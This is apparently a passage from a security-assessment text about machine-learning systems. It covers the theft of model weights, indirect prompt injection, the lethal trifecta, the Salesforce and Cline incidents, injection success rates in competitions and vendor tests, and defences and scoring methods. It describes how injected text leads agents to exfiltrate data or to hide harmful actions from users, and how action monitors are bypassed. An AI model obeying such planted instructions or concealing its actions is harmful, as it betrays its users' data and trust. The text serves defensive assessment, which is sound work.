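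Many of these routes would be OR branches in an attack tree, so an attacker needs only one of them to work. For example, excellent password security doesn't stop someone from walking out with an unencrypted backup.

The levels are based on expert judgement. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no measures would seriously hinder the strongest attackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

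*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI agents available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. An amateur with such an agent may now belong in a higher class of attacker, so an owner who chose a security level in 2024 should review it.

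### Which attackers the laboratories plan for

ASL-3 is Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders compromised by a state. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect later that month with the release of Claude Opus 4. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so a model that meets ASL-3 doesn't necessarily meet SL3.

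In its earlier policies, Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company replaced this approach in February 2026, mainly because it feared falling behind less responsible competitors. The July 2026 version of the policy has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations and for Anthropic's own safety roadmap.

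Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level based on what a model can do. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, mass manipulation, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that could replace any of its AI research teams. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not necessarily its list of measures.

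For weapons, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a stolen model have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. This assumes that a more capable thief wouldn't pass the model on. If a state agency or criminal group stole the weights and published them, people with few resources would have them too.

Google also says its recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them, and it may accept weaker security if similar models are no better protected. A company that depends on one of these models can therefore treat the developer's commitment as a "no" to M only for certain attackers.

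### Keeping the model out of reach

Access control reduces the number of people who could leak or steal the weights. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included giving employees only temporary access, approved by a colleague, and providing research tools that don't expose the weights. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

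Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but it is weak while the model is in use, as the phone apps show. Trusted hardware is meant to solve this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, which even the computer's administrator can't read. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that commercial products don't claim to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to get data out.

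Limits on outgoing data protect large models by making them slow to copy. Suppose a server sends its users 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, and the hardware blocks anything beyond that 40 kilobytes a second. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 289 days to copy a one-terabyte model, or about 72 days if the weights were first compressed to a quarter of their size. A 30-megabyte phone-app model would take only 12.5 minutes, so the limit does little to protect small models.

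RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to make larger transfers by carrying encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

The owner of a small model can keep it on a server instead of shipping it in an app. This removes the easiest way to copy the model and lets the owner monitor and cap queries, but users then need an internet connection and have to send their data to the owner.

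Replacing a public base model is harder. Training a new one from scratch makes B false, but it costs more and may give a less accurate product. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves B true. Hu, Gu and colleagues' results suggest that switching to another version of the same base may not help much. An owner who keeps the public base should test the finished system with adversarial inputs made using that base, and consider adversarial training against them.

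### Why publication cannot be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and pass it on. Removing the original download doesn't delete those copies, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. The developer can fix a weakness in the next version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. By contrast, a provider that keeps its model on a server can change the interface for every user at once, as OpenAI and Google did after Carlini and colleagues' attack.

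Once M becomes true for a given model, it therefore can't reliably be made false again. An owner who discovers a theft can retrain the model, which turns the stolen copy into a surrogate for the new one. Retraining helps against evasion only if attacks on the old model transfer poorly to the new one, and it doesn't stop people from using the stolen model directly.

Publishing a model also has benefits, because outsiders can test it, adapt it and run it without sending their data to anyone. Google allows the release of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. But the developer can't reverse a release, so the assessment has to cover what people might do with the model years later, using better tools and cheaper computers.

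### The argument over secrecy

Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Critics of secret models similarly argue that a secret can leak without the owner noticing, and that an owner who relies on secrecy may neglect to harden the model. Secrecy also denies honest researchers the parameters, which they often need to look for backdoors. Attackers can do without the secret by using a surrogate or a public base model.

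Defenders of secrecy can reply that a model's weights are more like the key than the cipher, because they are specific files that the owner can guard and, at considerable expense, replace. Also, a good cipher remains secure after publication, but developers don't yet know how to train a model that withstands every attacker who has its parameters. Publishing the weights would therefore remove an obstacle to attackers without adding another defence.

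The reply is convincing for the weights but much less so for the architecture or the name of the base model, which are easier to discover. Owners who keep the weights secret can still measure how much they depend on that secrecy by having testers attack the model both with and without the weights. Suppose the bank's testers get 90 of 100 forged payslips past the classifier with the weights, but only 20 without them. The bank would then know that a leak could turn a manageable problem into a serious one, and it could decide in advance to confirm every applicant's salary if the weights leaked.

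## What can an attacker do who controls text that the model reads?

An attacker who can't influence training, query the model or get a copy of it may still be able to write something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in that text and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to the model's output. *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), a security guideline from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), gives the example of a web page that contains false claims and a hidden instruction telling any AI that checks them to conclude they are true. A chatbot asked to fact-check the page may then tell its user that the claims are true.

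In direct prompt injection, users type the malicious instructions themselves. A provider can ban those users, but the user in an indirect attack is usually honest, and the model acts with that user's permissions.

### Why models follow instructions they find

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside text into one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the outside text and train the model to give it less weight, but the model only learns a tendency to do so.

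Better markers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because users often want a model to follow instructions it finds. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, imagines a malicious software package whose instructions include downloading some extra files before running the tests. The downloader steals data. Legitimate packages routinely include similar instructions, so the agent can't recognise the attack from the wording alone.

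### Who can write what the model reads

An assessor can look for this attack by listing every source of the model's input and asking who can write to each one. Asking only whether outsiders can query the model will miss it.

| What the model reads | Who might be able to write to it |
|---|---|
| Emails, contact forms, uploaded documents | Anyone |
| Web pages | The site's owner, commenters, advertisers |
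| Code repositories | Anyone who can report a problem or propose a change |
| Internal documents that the system searches | Employees, and outsiders whose files employees have saved |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's supplier, and anyone whose text the tool fetches |
| Memory of earlier sessions | Anyone whose text the model read in those sessions |

What an attacker can control may differ between the text a model reads and its training data. For example, online advertisements do not end up in web training data, but they do appear in the screenshots that some agents use to operate a computer.

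Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because users rarely see them. An agent reads them to decide which tool to use, so a malicious supplier can put instructions there. An attack can also last longer if the agent has memory. If the agent saves an attacker's instruction as a note, it may follow that instruction weeks later in a session with no outside text.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The model reads text that an attacker could have written (U), it can reach private data (R), and it can send information out (O):

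Theft = U AND R AND O

Each condition is a cut set by itself, so the owner can block this route by removing any one of them. Other kinds of harm need less. If A means that the agent can take a harmful action, such as deleting files or making a payment, then

Damage = U AND A  
False answer = U

| Condition removed | Example | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| U | The assistant reads only documents that trusted staff wrote | Nothing, unless one of the staff is the attacker |
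| R | A research agent has no access to files or accounts | Give false answers, take harmful actions |
| O | The assistant cannot send email, open web addresses or load outside images | Give false answers, change or delete data |

If the owner also removes A, the only harm an attacker can still cause is false answers. Removing U would prevent all three kinds of harm, but many products are built to read outside text. According to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, Meta's security researchers developed the idea into an "Agents Rule of Two". An assessor who applies such a rule should still check for A, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files is dangerous even without access to private data.

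Willison considers O the easiest condition to remove without making the product much less useful. In 2025 he listed 14 earlier cases in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. He noted that the vendors had fixed almost all the known cases promptly, usually by closing the outward channel.

### How researchers leaked data from Salesforce

In September 2025, Sasi Levi and the security company Noma demonstrated an attack on an AI agent made by Salesforce, which sells customer management software to businesses. Willison describes how it worked. Companies can put a public form on their website, and Salesforce stores each submission as a sales lead. The researchers submitted instructions through such a form. When an employee asked the agent about that lead, it read the instructions, looked up the email addresses of other leads and put them in the web address of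 an image. Loading the image sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

All three conditions held: strangers could fill in the form (U), the agent could read the other leads (R), and the page could load an outside image (O). Salesforce had tried to block O by allowing images only from trusted domains, but one domain on the list had expired and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. The form still accepts text from strangers, so the fix depends on keeping O blocked.

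This was a demonstration, but attackers have also caused real damage. According to AgentWiki, someone put instructions in the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding tool. A bot that sorted the reports followed the instructions, and the attack led to the theft of the credentials used to publish Cline and to the release of a malicious package.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Participants saw a conversation in which an agent was working on a task, and they wrote one piece of the outside text it would read. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final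 answer. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in only about half of those. But participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

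An average rate also hides large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 each. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, the probability of breaking any given scenario would be

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%

Participants broke only 13 of the 37, or 35%. Some tasks were evidently much easier to hijack than others, so an owner can't assume the average applies to their own system.

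Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks developed on a weak public model may therefore be of little use against a strong one, while an attack that works on a strong model is likely to work on others.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the company's model, Beam, and ten others. Every model received the same fixed message, written to look like a request from the user to complete the attacker's goal first. On two sets of tasks, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% and 45.4% for Inkling 1T. It succeeded against Beam 3.1% and 3.6% of the time.

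A low success rate for a fixed message is weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario and varied its approach. Individual injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios the attacker could find one that did. A low success rate can also mean that a model isn't very capable. The fixed message worked on Nemotron 3 Ultra in only 4.6% of episodes on the second set of tasks, but the model completed only 21.7% of those tasks when nobody was attacking it.

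Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With Anthropic's automatic check of the agent's actions switched on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without the check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic review and 19.03% without it.

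The attacks were new to every model tested, but Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older Claude model, not against the automatic checks. Zero successes in 72 scenarios also doesn't mean zero risk. If attacks succeeded in 4% of scenarios like these, a test of 72 would still have no successes about one time in 20.

The table shows why the rates aren't comparable.

| Test | Attack | Success rate |
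|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People refined their own attacks and usually had to hide the result | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Reflection AI | One fixed message, with no added defence | 0% to 45.4% |
| Anthropic | Attacks optimised against an older Claude model, with automatic checks on | 0% for three Claude models, 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Developers also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures from around the time of GPT-5.2 and found that only one reported how attack success changed between 1 and 200 attempts. An owner choosing a model should ask for this data, because an attacker who sends emails can usually try more than once.

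### Limiting what the system can do

*Permissions* can make R or A false. 総務省's *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), the annex to the ministry's guideline, recommends giving the software that connects a model to its tools only the permissions it needs. If that software can read a database but not change it, no injection can make it delete records. The annex also recommends letting the model search only the documents the current user is entitled to see. This stops an employee from using a chatbot to read other departments' files. It's less effective against indirect injection, because the victim may be a manager entitled to see nearly everything.

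*Isolation* usually targets O. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, restricts ChatGPT's web requests. OpenAI warns that injected instructions can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and the accuracy of its answers. Willison welcomes the mode because it enforces fixed rules instead of relying on another AI model that an attacker might also fool.

Fixed rules can still have gaps, because O holds if any one of many channels is open. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only the sites on a list, but the list included Anthropic's own site, so researchers got files out by having Cowork upload them to an attacker's Anthropic account. Another researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited a rule that let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. His site offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out its user's name by following one link after another.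 Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting Claude follow such links.

*Human approval* should add a condition, since the attacker also has to get the action past a person, but people approve almost every request. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted 97% of requests for permission. It then had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

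The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline during a session suggests that asking less often would help. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. An owner could have the agent ask for approval only for a few serious actions and show the user exactly what each one will do.

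*Separating planning from untrusted data* keeps outside text from determining the agent's actions. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs. In a typical version, one part of the system makes a plan from the user's request before it reads anything else. A second part reads the outside text but can't use any tools, and it returns only the information the plan needs. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the total from an invoice to an accountant. Instructions in the invoice might change the total but not the recipient.

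This works less well when the right action depends on the text, such as when a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in their inbox. Willison also points out that such designs help developers but not users who combine tools from different suppliers, because no single developer controls the combined system.

Suppose the bank in the earlier examples gives loan officers an assistant that reads applicants' letters, looks up customer records and sends emails. All three conditions for theft then hold. The bank can't remove U, but it can give the assistant only the current applicant's records, allow emails only to colleagues, and block outside links and images. A malicious letter could still make the assistant falsely report that an employer had confirmed the applicant's salary, so the bank's staff should check with the employer themselves.

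### Hardening the model

Developers can train a model to prioritize the provider's rules over the user's request, and both over text from outside. A provider can also add rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Reflection AI tested a short policy that told the agent to treat outside text as data and ignore any instructions in it. The attack success rate against Inkling 1T fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on one set of tasks and from 45.4% to 4.6% on a second set. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it fell from 38.6% to 11.6% on the second set.

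Adding the policy takes almost no effort, and it had little consistent effect on how many ordinary tasks the models completed. But the attack message stayed the same, and a real attacker could rewrite it to get around the policy.

Filters look for malicious instructions in the input or for harmful actions in the output. The ministry's annex recommends combining lists of forbidden words with a language model used as a filter, because the lists miss new attacks and the model can make mistakes. Anthropic's automatic check is a filter on actions, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. The British company Apollo Research then attacked it with synthetic examples. After Anthropic made improvements, the filter missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%.

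Anthropic argues that its check is safer than the way people actually review commands. Willison accepts this but wants more independent evidence that it stops injections. He considers even 99% a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The check is a clear improvement for a developer who would otherwise approve every command, but if an agent can reach data that must never leak, a miss rate of 11% or 7% is too high to justify its owner leaving all three conditions true.

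### What the Japanese guideline asks of developers and providers

The ministry's guideline divides the work between AI developers, who build models, and AI providers, who build services with them. It lists six main measures against indirect prompt injection, and only the last can make a condition false.

| Measure | Who carries it out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on safety standards and the priority of instructions | Developer | Hardens |
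| Put security rules in the system prompt | Provider | Hardens |
| Check the user's input | Provider | Hardens |
| Check outside data and mark it as outside data | Provider | Hardens |
| Check the output | Provider | Hardens |
| Limit permissions | Provider | Can remove access to data or harmful actions |

This division suits a provider that buys a model from another company and can't retrain it, but still controls everything else, including the permissions. The ministry says it doesn't intend the guideline to settle who is responsible for a particular threat. It also warns that these measures can't remove the risk completely and expects companies to combine several of them.

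The guideline works through two examples, an internal chatbot that searches company documents and a public chatbot that looks up information on the open internet. The ministry includes permissions among the main measures for the internal chatbot but not for the public one. This fits the conditions, since the public chatbot can reach little private data as long as its developers follow the ministry's advice to keep passwords and similar secrets out of its system prompt.

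The guideline leaves out AI agents because the ministry considers the technology too unsettled to define their specific threats and countermeasures. The expert panel that prepared the draft, AI セキュリティ分科会 (2025), instead refers readers to a threat model for agents from OWASP, a software security community. Providers of agents can still use the ministry's measures, but they also need to check every tool for new ways to read outside text, reach private data, send information out or do damage. They should repeat the check whenever a tool is added, because an email reader and a web browser that are each harmless alone can together meet the three conditions when one agent has both.

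## How can conditions be graded instead of answered yes or no?

If developers can answer only "yes" or "no", a condition that any amateur could meet counts the same as one that would take a team of professionals six months. RAND's attacker classes address this for stolen models by grading the attacker. An assessor can also grade the attack itself by estimating how much time, skill and access it would require. The resulting rating of *attack feasibility* describes how easily an attacker could meet the attack's conditions.

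### Points for time, skill and access

Security evaluators have rated attacks on ordinary products this way for many years. Those who certify smart cards and firewalls under the Common Criteria, an international standard, estimate the "attack potential" an attacker would need. They give points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, includes a version of this scheme.

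The table shows the points in the vehicle standard, with invented ratings for two attacks on the bank's payslip classifier.

| Factor | Possible points | Alter a payslip using a surrogate | Steal the model from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 |
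| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 27 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Altering a payslip therefore rates high and stealing the model very low.

The factors depend on each other. A layman might need six months (17 points) to do what an expert could do in a week (6 points for expertise + 1 for time = 7 points). The evaluator should rate the combination with the fewest points, because a sensible attacker would choose it.

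A point total can't naturally express that an attack is impossible, so Common Criteria evaluators treat an attack as unexploitable if the attacker has no opportunity at all, whatever its other points. Neither standard has a separate factor for access to training data or to a model's outputs. An assessor can count a cap on queries under opportunity and the model's parameters under knowledge, but gets no guidance on how much lower the total should be when a fraudster sees scores instead of labels.

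### Letting experts weigh the conditions

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) presents a scale built specifically for machine learning. The paper lists 11 kinds of access an attacker might have, such as access to the training data, the labels or the objects in front of a camera, and eight kinds of knowledge, from a general idea of the model's task to complete knowledge of the whole system. For each known type of attack, it records whether the attack needs each of these fully, partly or not at all.

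The researchers then had to decide how much each condition should count. Ranking dozens of things at once is hard, so they used the analytic hierarchy process, a method for making group decisions. It sorts the items into a hierarchy and has experts compare only two items from the same level at a time. Experts were typically asked which of two capabilities is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-level scale.

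The answers go into a table A, in which the entry aᵢⱼ is the number of times harder condition i is to meet than condition j. The weights w are the solution of

A · w = λ · w

with the largest possible λ. If the expert's answers agree perfectly with one another, λ equals n, the number of conditions. Otherwise it is larger, and a consistency ratio measures by how much:

CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

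RI is the average value of the expression in square brackets for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three conditions.

Suppose an expert thinks a copy of the model is 3 times as hard to get as the training data, and the training data 3 times as hard to get as similar data. A perfectly consistent expert would then rate the model 9 times as hard to get as similar data. If the expert says 5 instead, the weights are 0.64 for the model, 0.26 for the training data and 0.10 for similar data, and the consistency ratio is about 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.1. If the expert says that similar data is 3 times as hard to get as the model, which contradicts the other answers, the ratio rises to about 1.15.

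Eight experts in machine learning attacks and cybersecurity filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers asked anyone whose ratio exceeded 0.1 to revise their answers. The experts scored 0.75 on a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. They considered the deployed model file the hardest thing to get, and similar data and access to sensors among the easiest. The severity of an attack is a weighted average that also includes the harm it does, how well it works and how complex it is.

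| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion, seeing only labels | 7.9 |
| Membership inference through queries | 7.7 |
| Evasion, seeing scores | 7.6 |
| Evasion, white-box | 6.9 |
| Targeted poisoning, using a surrogate | 6.3 |
| Targeted poisoning, white-box | 5.6 |

The attacks that require the least from the attacker score highest. Bitton and colleagues attribute poisoning's low scores to its need for write access to the training data. That was reasonable for a company that trains on its own records, but Carlini and colleagues later found that outsiders can cheaply poison data collected from the web. Experts' weights can therefore go out of date even when the experts agree.

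These severity scores also describe an average system. Evasion that uses only a model's labels ranks above evasion that uses its output scores because more systems allow it, but an attacker can use either against a system that shows output scores. Because severity is a weighted average, extraction would still score 8.0 for a model that nobody outside the company can query. The researchers needed a second tool to find out which attacks a particular system allows.

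### Following an attacker through a network

MulVAL is an open-source program that works out the routes an attacker could take through a computer network. Its users give it facts, such as which programs run on which machines and what the firewalls let through, and rules for what an attacker can do given those facts. One rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a program with a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network. MulVAL chains the rules together into a graph similar to an attack tree.

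MulVAL originally could not distinguish training data files from other files. Bitton and colleagues added rules for attacks on models, along with facts about which data each model learns from and where the company stores that data. Their rule for label-only evasion has five conditions, including query access and knowledge of the model's task, and their rule for poisoning with a surrogate has ten, including write access to the training data and regular retraining.

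They then put numbers on the graph. A flaw in ordinary software gets a likelihood of 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on how complex it is to exploit. An attack on a model gets one of the same three values, depending on how well it performs. Every other fact gets 1, so whether the attacker can query the model is still a yes-or-no question. The likelihood of conditions joined by AND is the product of their likelihoods. Two routes joined by OR have the likelihood

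p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

and the risk is the likelihood multiplied by the impact.

The researchers demonstrated the method on a small invented company network with two routes to evasion. On the first, the attacker queries the public prediction service until an altered input works. On the second, the attacker takes over the company's web server and uses it to reach an internal database. A flaw in the database lets the attacker insert poisoned training data, and the model retrains every hour.

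Evasion by queries: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20  
Evasion by poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

The last number in each line is the impact. Poisoning does twice as much harm as an attack through queries, but the attacker has to exploit two more flaws, so the researchers recommend closing the query route first.

This ranking is fragile. The three likelihoods are weights from a common formula for scoring the severity of software flaws, not measured frequencies. The paper also assigns them inconsistently. Its general formula gives 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly, while its worked example does the opposite. The example's order makes more sense, but the general formula's values would reverse the ranking, giving poisoning a risk of 0.203 and the query attack 0.201. An owner should be wary of any priority that depends on such small choices.

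### A graded questionnaire for system owners

*FRAME*, also from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, needs less technical information about the network. The owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and then answers 33 questions. Eleven cover how much harm different outcomes would do, 18 cover factors that affect how feasible an attack is, and four cover the system itself. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the owner's system. For an online shop, a general question about how easily the attacker could tamper with the training data becomes a question about planting product reviews. The program converts answers such as "very easy" or "hard" into numbers between 0 and 1.

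The researchers had already listed, with help from experts, which factors each attack depends on. The feasibility of attack a is the product of the scores of those factors:

F(a) = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × …

One of the factors is how easily the attacker can deliver the attack. Since this can differ between a digital attack (uploading a file) and a physical one (holding something up to a camera), the program calculates the two separately. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

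N(a) = [log(F(a) + ε) − min] / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among all the attacks, and ε is a small number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero.

For evidence on how well attacks work, the researchers used a language model to extract success rates from papers published since 2010. If no paper matches the owner's system exactly, the program averages looser matches and gives closer ones more weight:

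SR = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each B is the average success rate in a group of similarly close matches, and w is the weight of that group. The likelihood of the attack is L = N × SR. If the attacker can use both digital and physical delivery, the program combines them as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical). The final score, out of 10, is

S(a) = 10 × L × I

where I is the impact. The paper's formula for impact multiplies together the values of (1 − severity) for each kind of harm. As printed, this would make a more harmful attack score lower, which contradicts the paper's own explanation, so the formula probably lacks a "1 −" at the front. With severities of 0.5 and 0.8, the printed version gives an impact of 0.1 and the corrected version 0.9.

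This graded method still needs some yes-or-no rules. If the system shows users only decisions, the factor for feedback is above zero, but an attack that needs scores can't work. The researchers therefore assign zero to such attacks, and to white-box attacks by someone who lacks complete knowledge of the model.

The method was tested on six real systems, including a filter for malicious emails, a traffic controller for mobile networks and a model that ranks product reviews. For each system, developers filled in the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks. Three experts discussed the results together and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems. For the review model, with an attacker who could post reviews and see where they appeared, evasion by trial and error scored highest, at 5.98. Evasion prepared on a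 surrogate model scored 5.59, and the highest-ranked attack of any other kind scored 2.85.

This support is weaker than it sounds because the experts saw the program's ranking before they judged it, and people tend to agree with a plausible list. A stronger test would have asked them to rank the attacks themselves first, or had someone try the attacks on the systems. The success rates also have limits. When the researchers checked 50 of the extracted records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. In addition, 56% of the papers were about computer vision, so an owner of a different kind of system may get a success rate based on papers that don't closely match it.

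Because feasibility is rescaled, the most feasible attack always gets 1, even on a system where every attack is difficult. The scores can therefore rank attacks on one system but can't show which of two systems is safer. The least feasible attack gets 0, even if it is possible.

The method also overstates how much countermeasures help. To allow for adversarial training, the researchers multiply an attack's score by its success rate after training, so a score of 6.0 and a rate of 30% give 1.8. But the original score already includes the success rate before training. If that rate was 80%, the program should multiply by 0.3/0.8, which gives 2.25.

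The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring might catch an attacker who sends thousands. Without that question, the bank's proposed cap on uploads might not change the assessment's result.

### Combining several routes

The conditions in the bank's evasion tree can be graded instead of answered yes or no. In this tree, the fraudster must submit a document and has three ways to prepare it. Suppose the assessor estimates the chance that a typical fraudster could meet each condition: I = 1, M = 0.05, Q AND L = 0.6 and D = 0.5. These numbers are invented.

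If the three routes are independent, the fraudster fails only when all three fail:

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.81

A simpler rule is to consider only the easiest route, which gives 0.6. The vehicle standard suggests this rule for a threat with several attack paths.

| Situation | Independent routes | Easiest route |
|---|---|---|
| No cap on uploads | 0.81 | 0.6 |
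| A cap cuts Q AND L to 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| A cap closes that route completely | 0.53 | 0.5 |

Both rules lead to the same advice. The cap is worth having, but no cap can bring the figure much below its new level, because the fraudster can still train a surrogate on similar payslips. Once the bank has a moderate cap, it should focus on countering the surrogate. A plain "yes" for each condition would have shown that evasion was possible, but not where the cap would stop helping.

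The true figure probably lies between the two rules, because the same people tend to be good at all three routes. Suppose half of all fraudsters are skilled, and each group has these chances:

| | M | Q AND L | D | At least one route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Unskilled | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The average for each route is the same as before, but the overall figure falls from 0.81 to 0.71. A second or third route adds little for skilled fraudsters, because nearly all of them would have succeeded anyway. If everyone who could use a harder route could also use the easiest one, the figure would be 0.6. But 0.81 could also be too low if the routes suited different people, such as employees for one and customers for another.

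Overlapping skills have the opposite effect on conditions joined by AND. In the poisoning route through Bitton and colleagues' example network, the attacker must succeed at three steps, and multiplying their likelihoods gives 0.15. But someone who can break into the web server is probably better than average at breaking into the database. If the overlap were complete, the route's likelihood would be that of the hardest step, 0.35. The risk would then be 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23, and poisoning would again rank above the query attack.

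A figure such as 0.81 is an estimate, not a measurement. If the assessor thinks D could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the result for independent routes could range from 0.73 to 0.89, even before allowing for doubt about the other conditions or about independence. Questionnaire grades are also hard to treat as probabilities, since "medium" on a five-step scale doesn't mean that half of all attackers would succeed. Multiplying such grades also makes the result depend on how the specialist divides up the questions. One question about an obstacle, graded 0.5, gives 0.5, but two questions about the same obstacle, each graded 0.5, give 0.25.

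An assessor can avoid most of these problems by reporting broad bands, such as high, medium and low, and checking whether the priorities stay the same under both combining rules and across a reasonable range of inputs. If a small change in one guess reverses the order of two attacks, the owner should treat them as equally urgent.

### When AI agents supply the expertise

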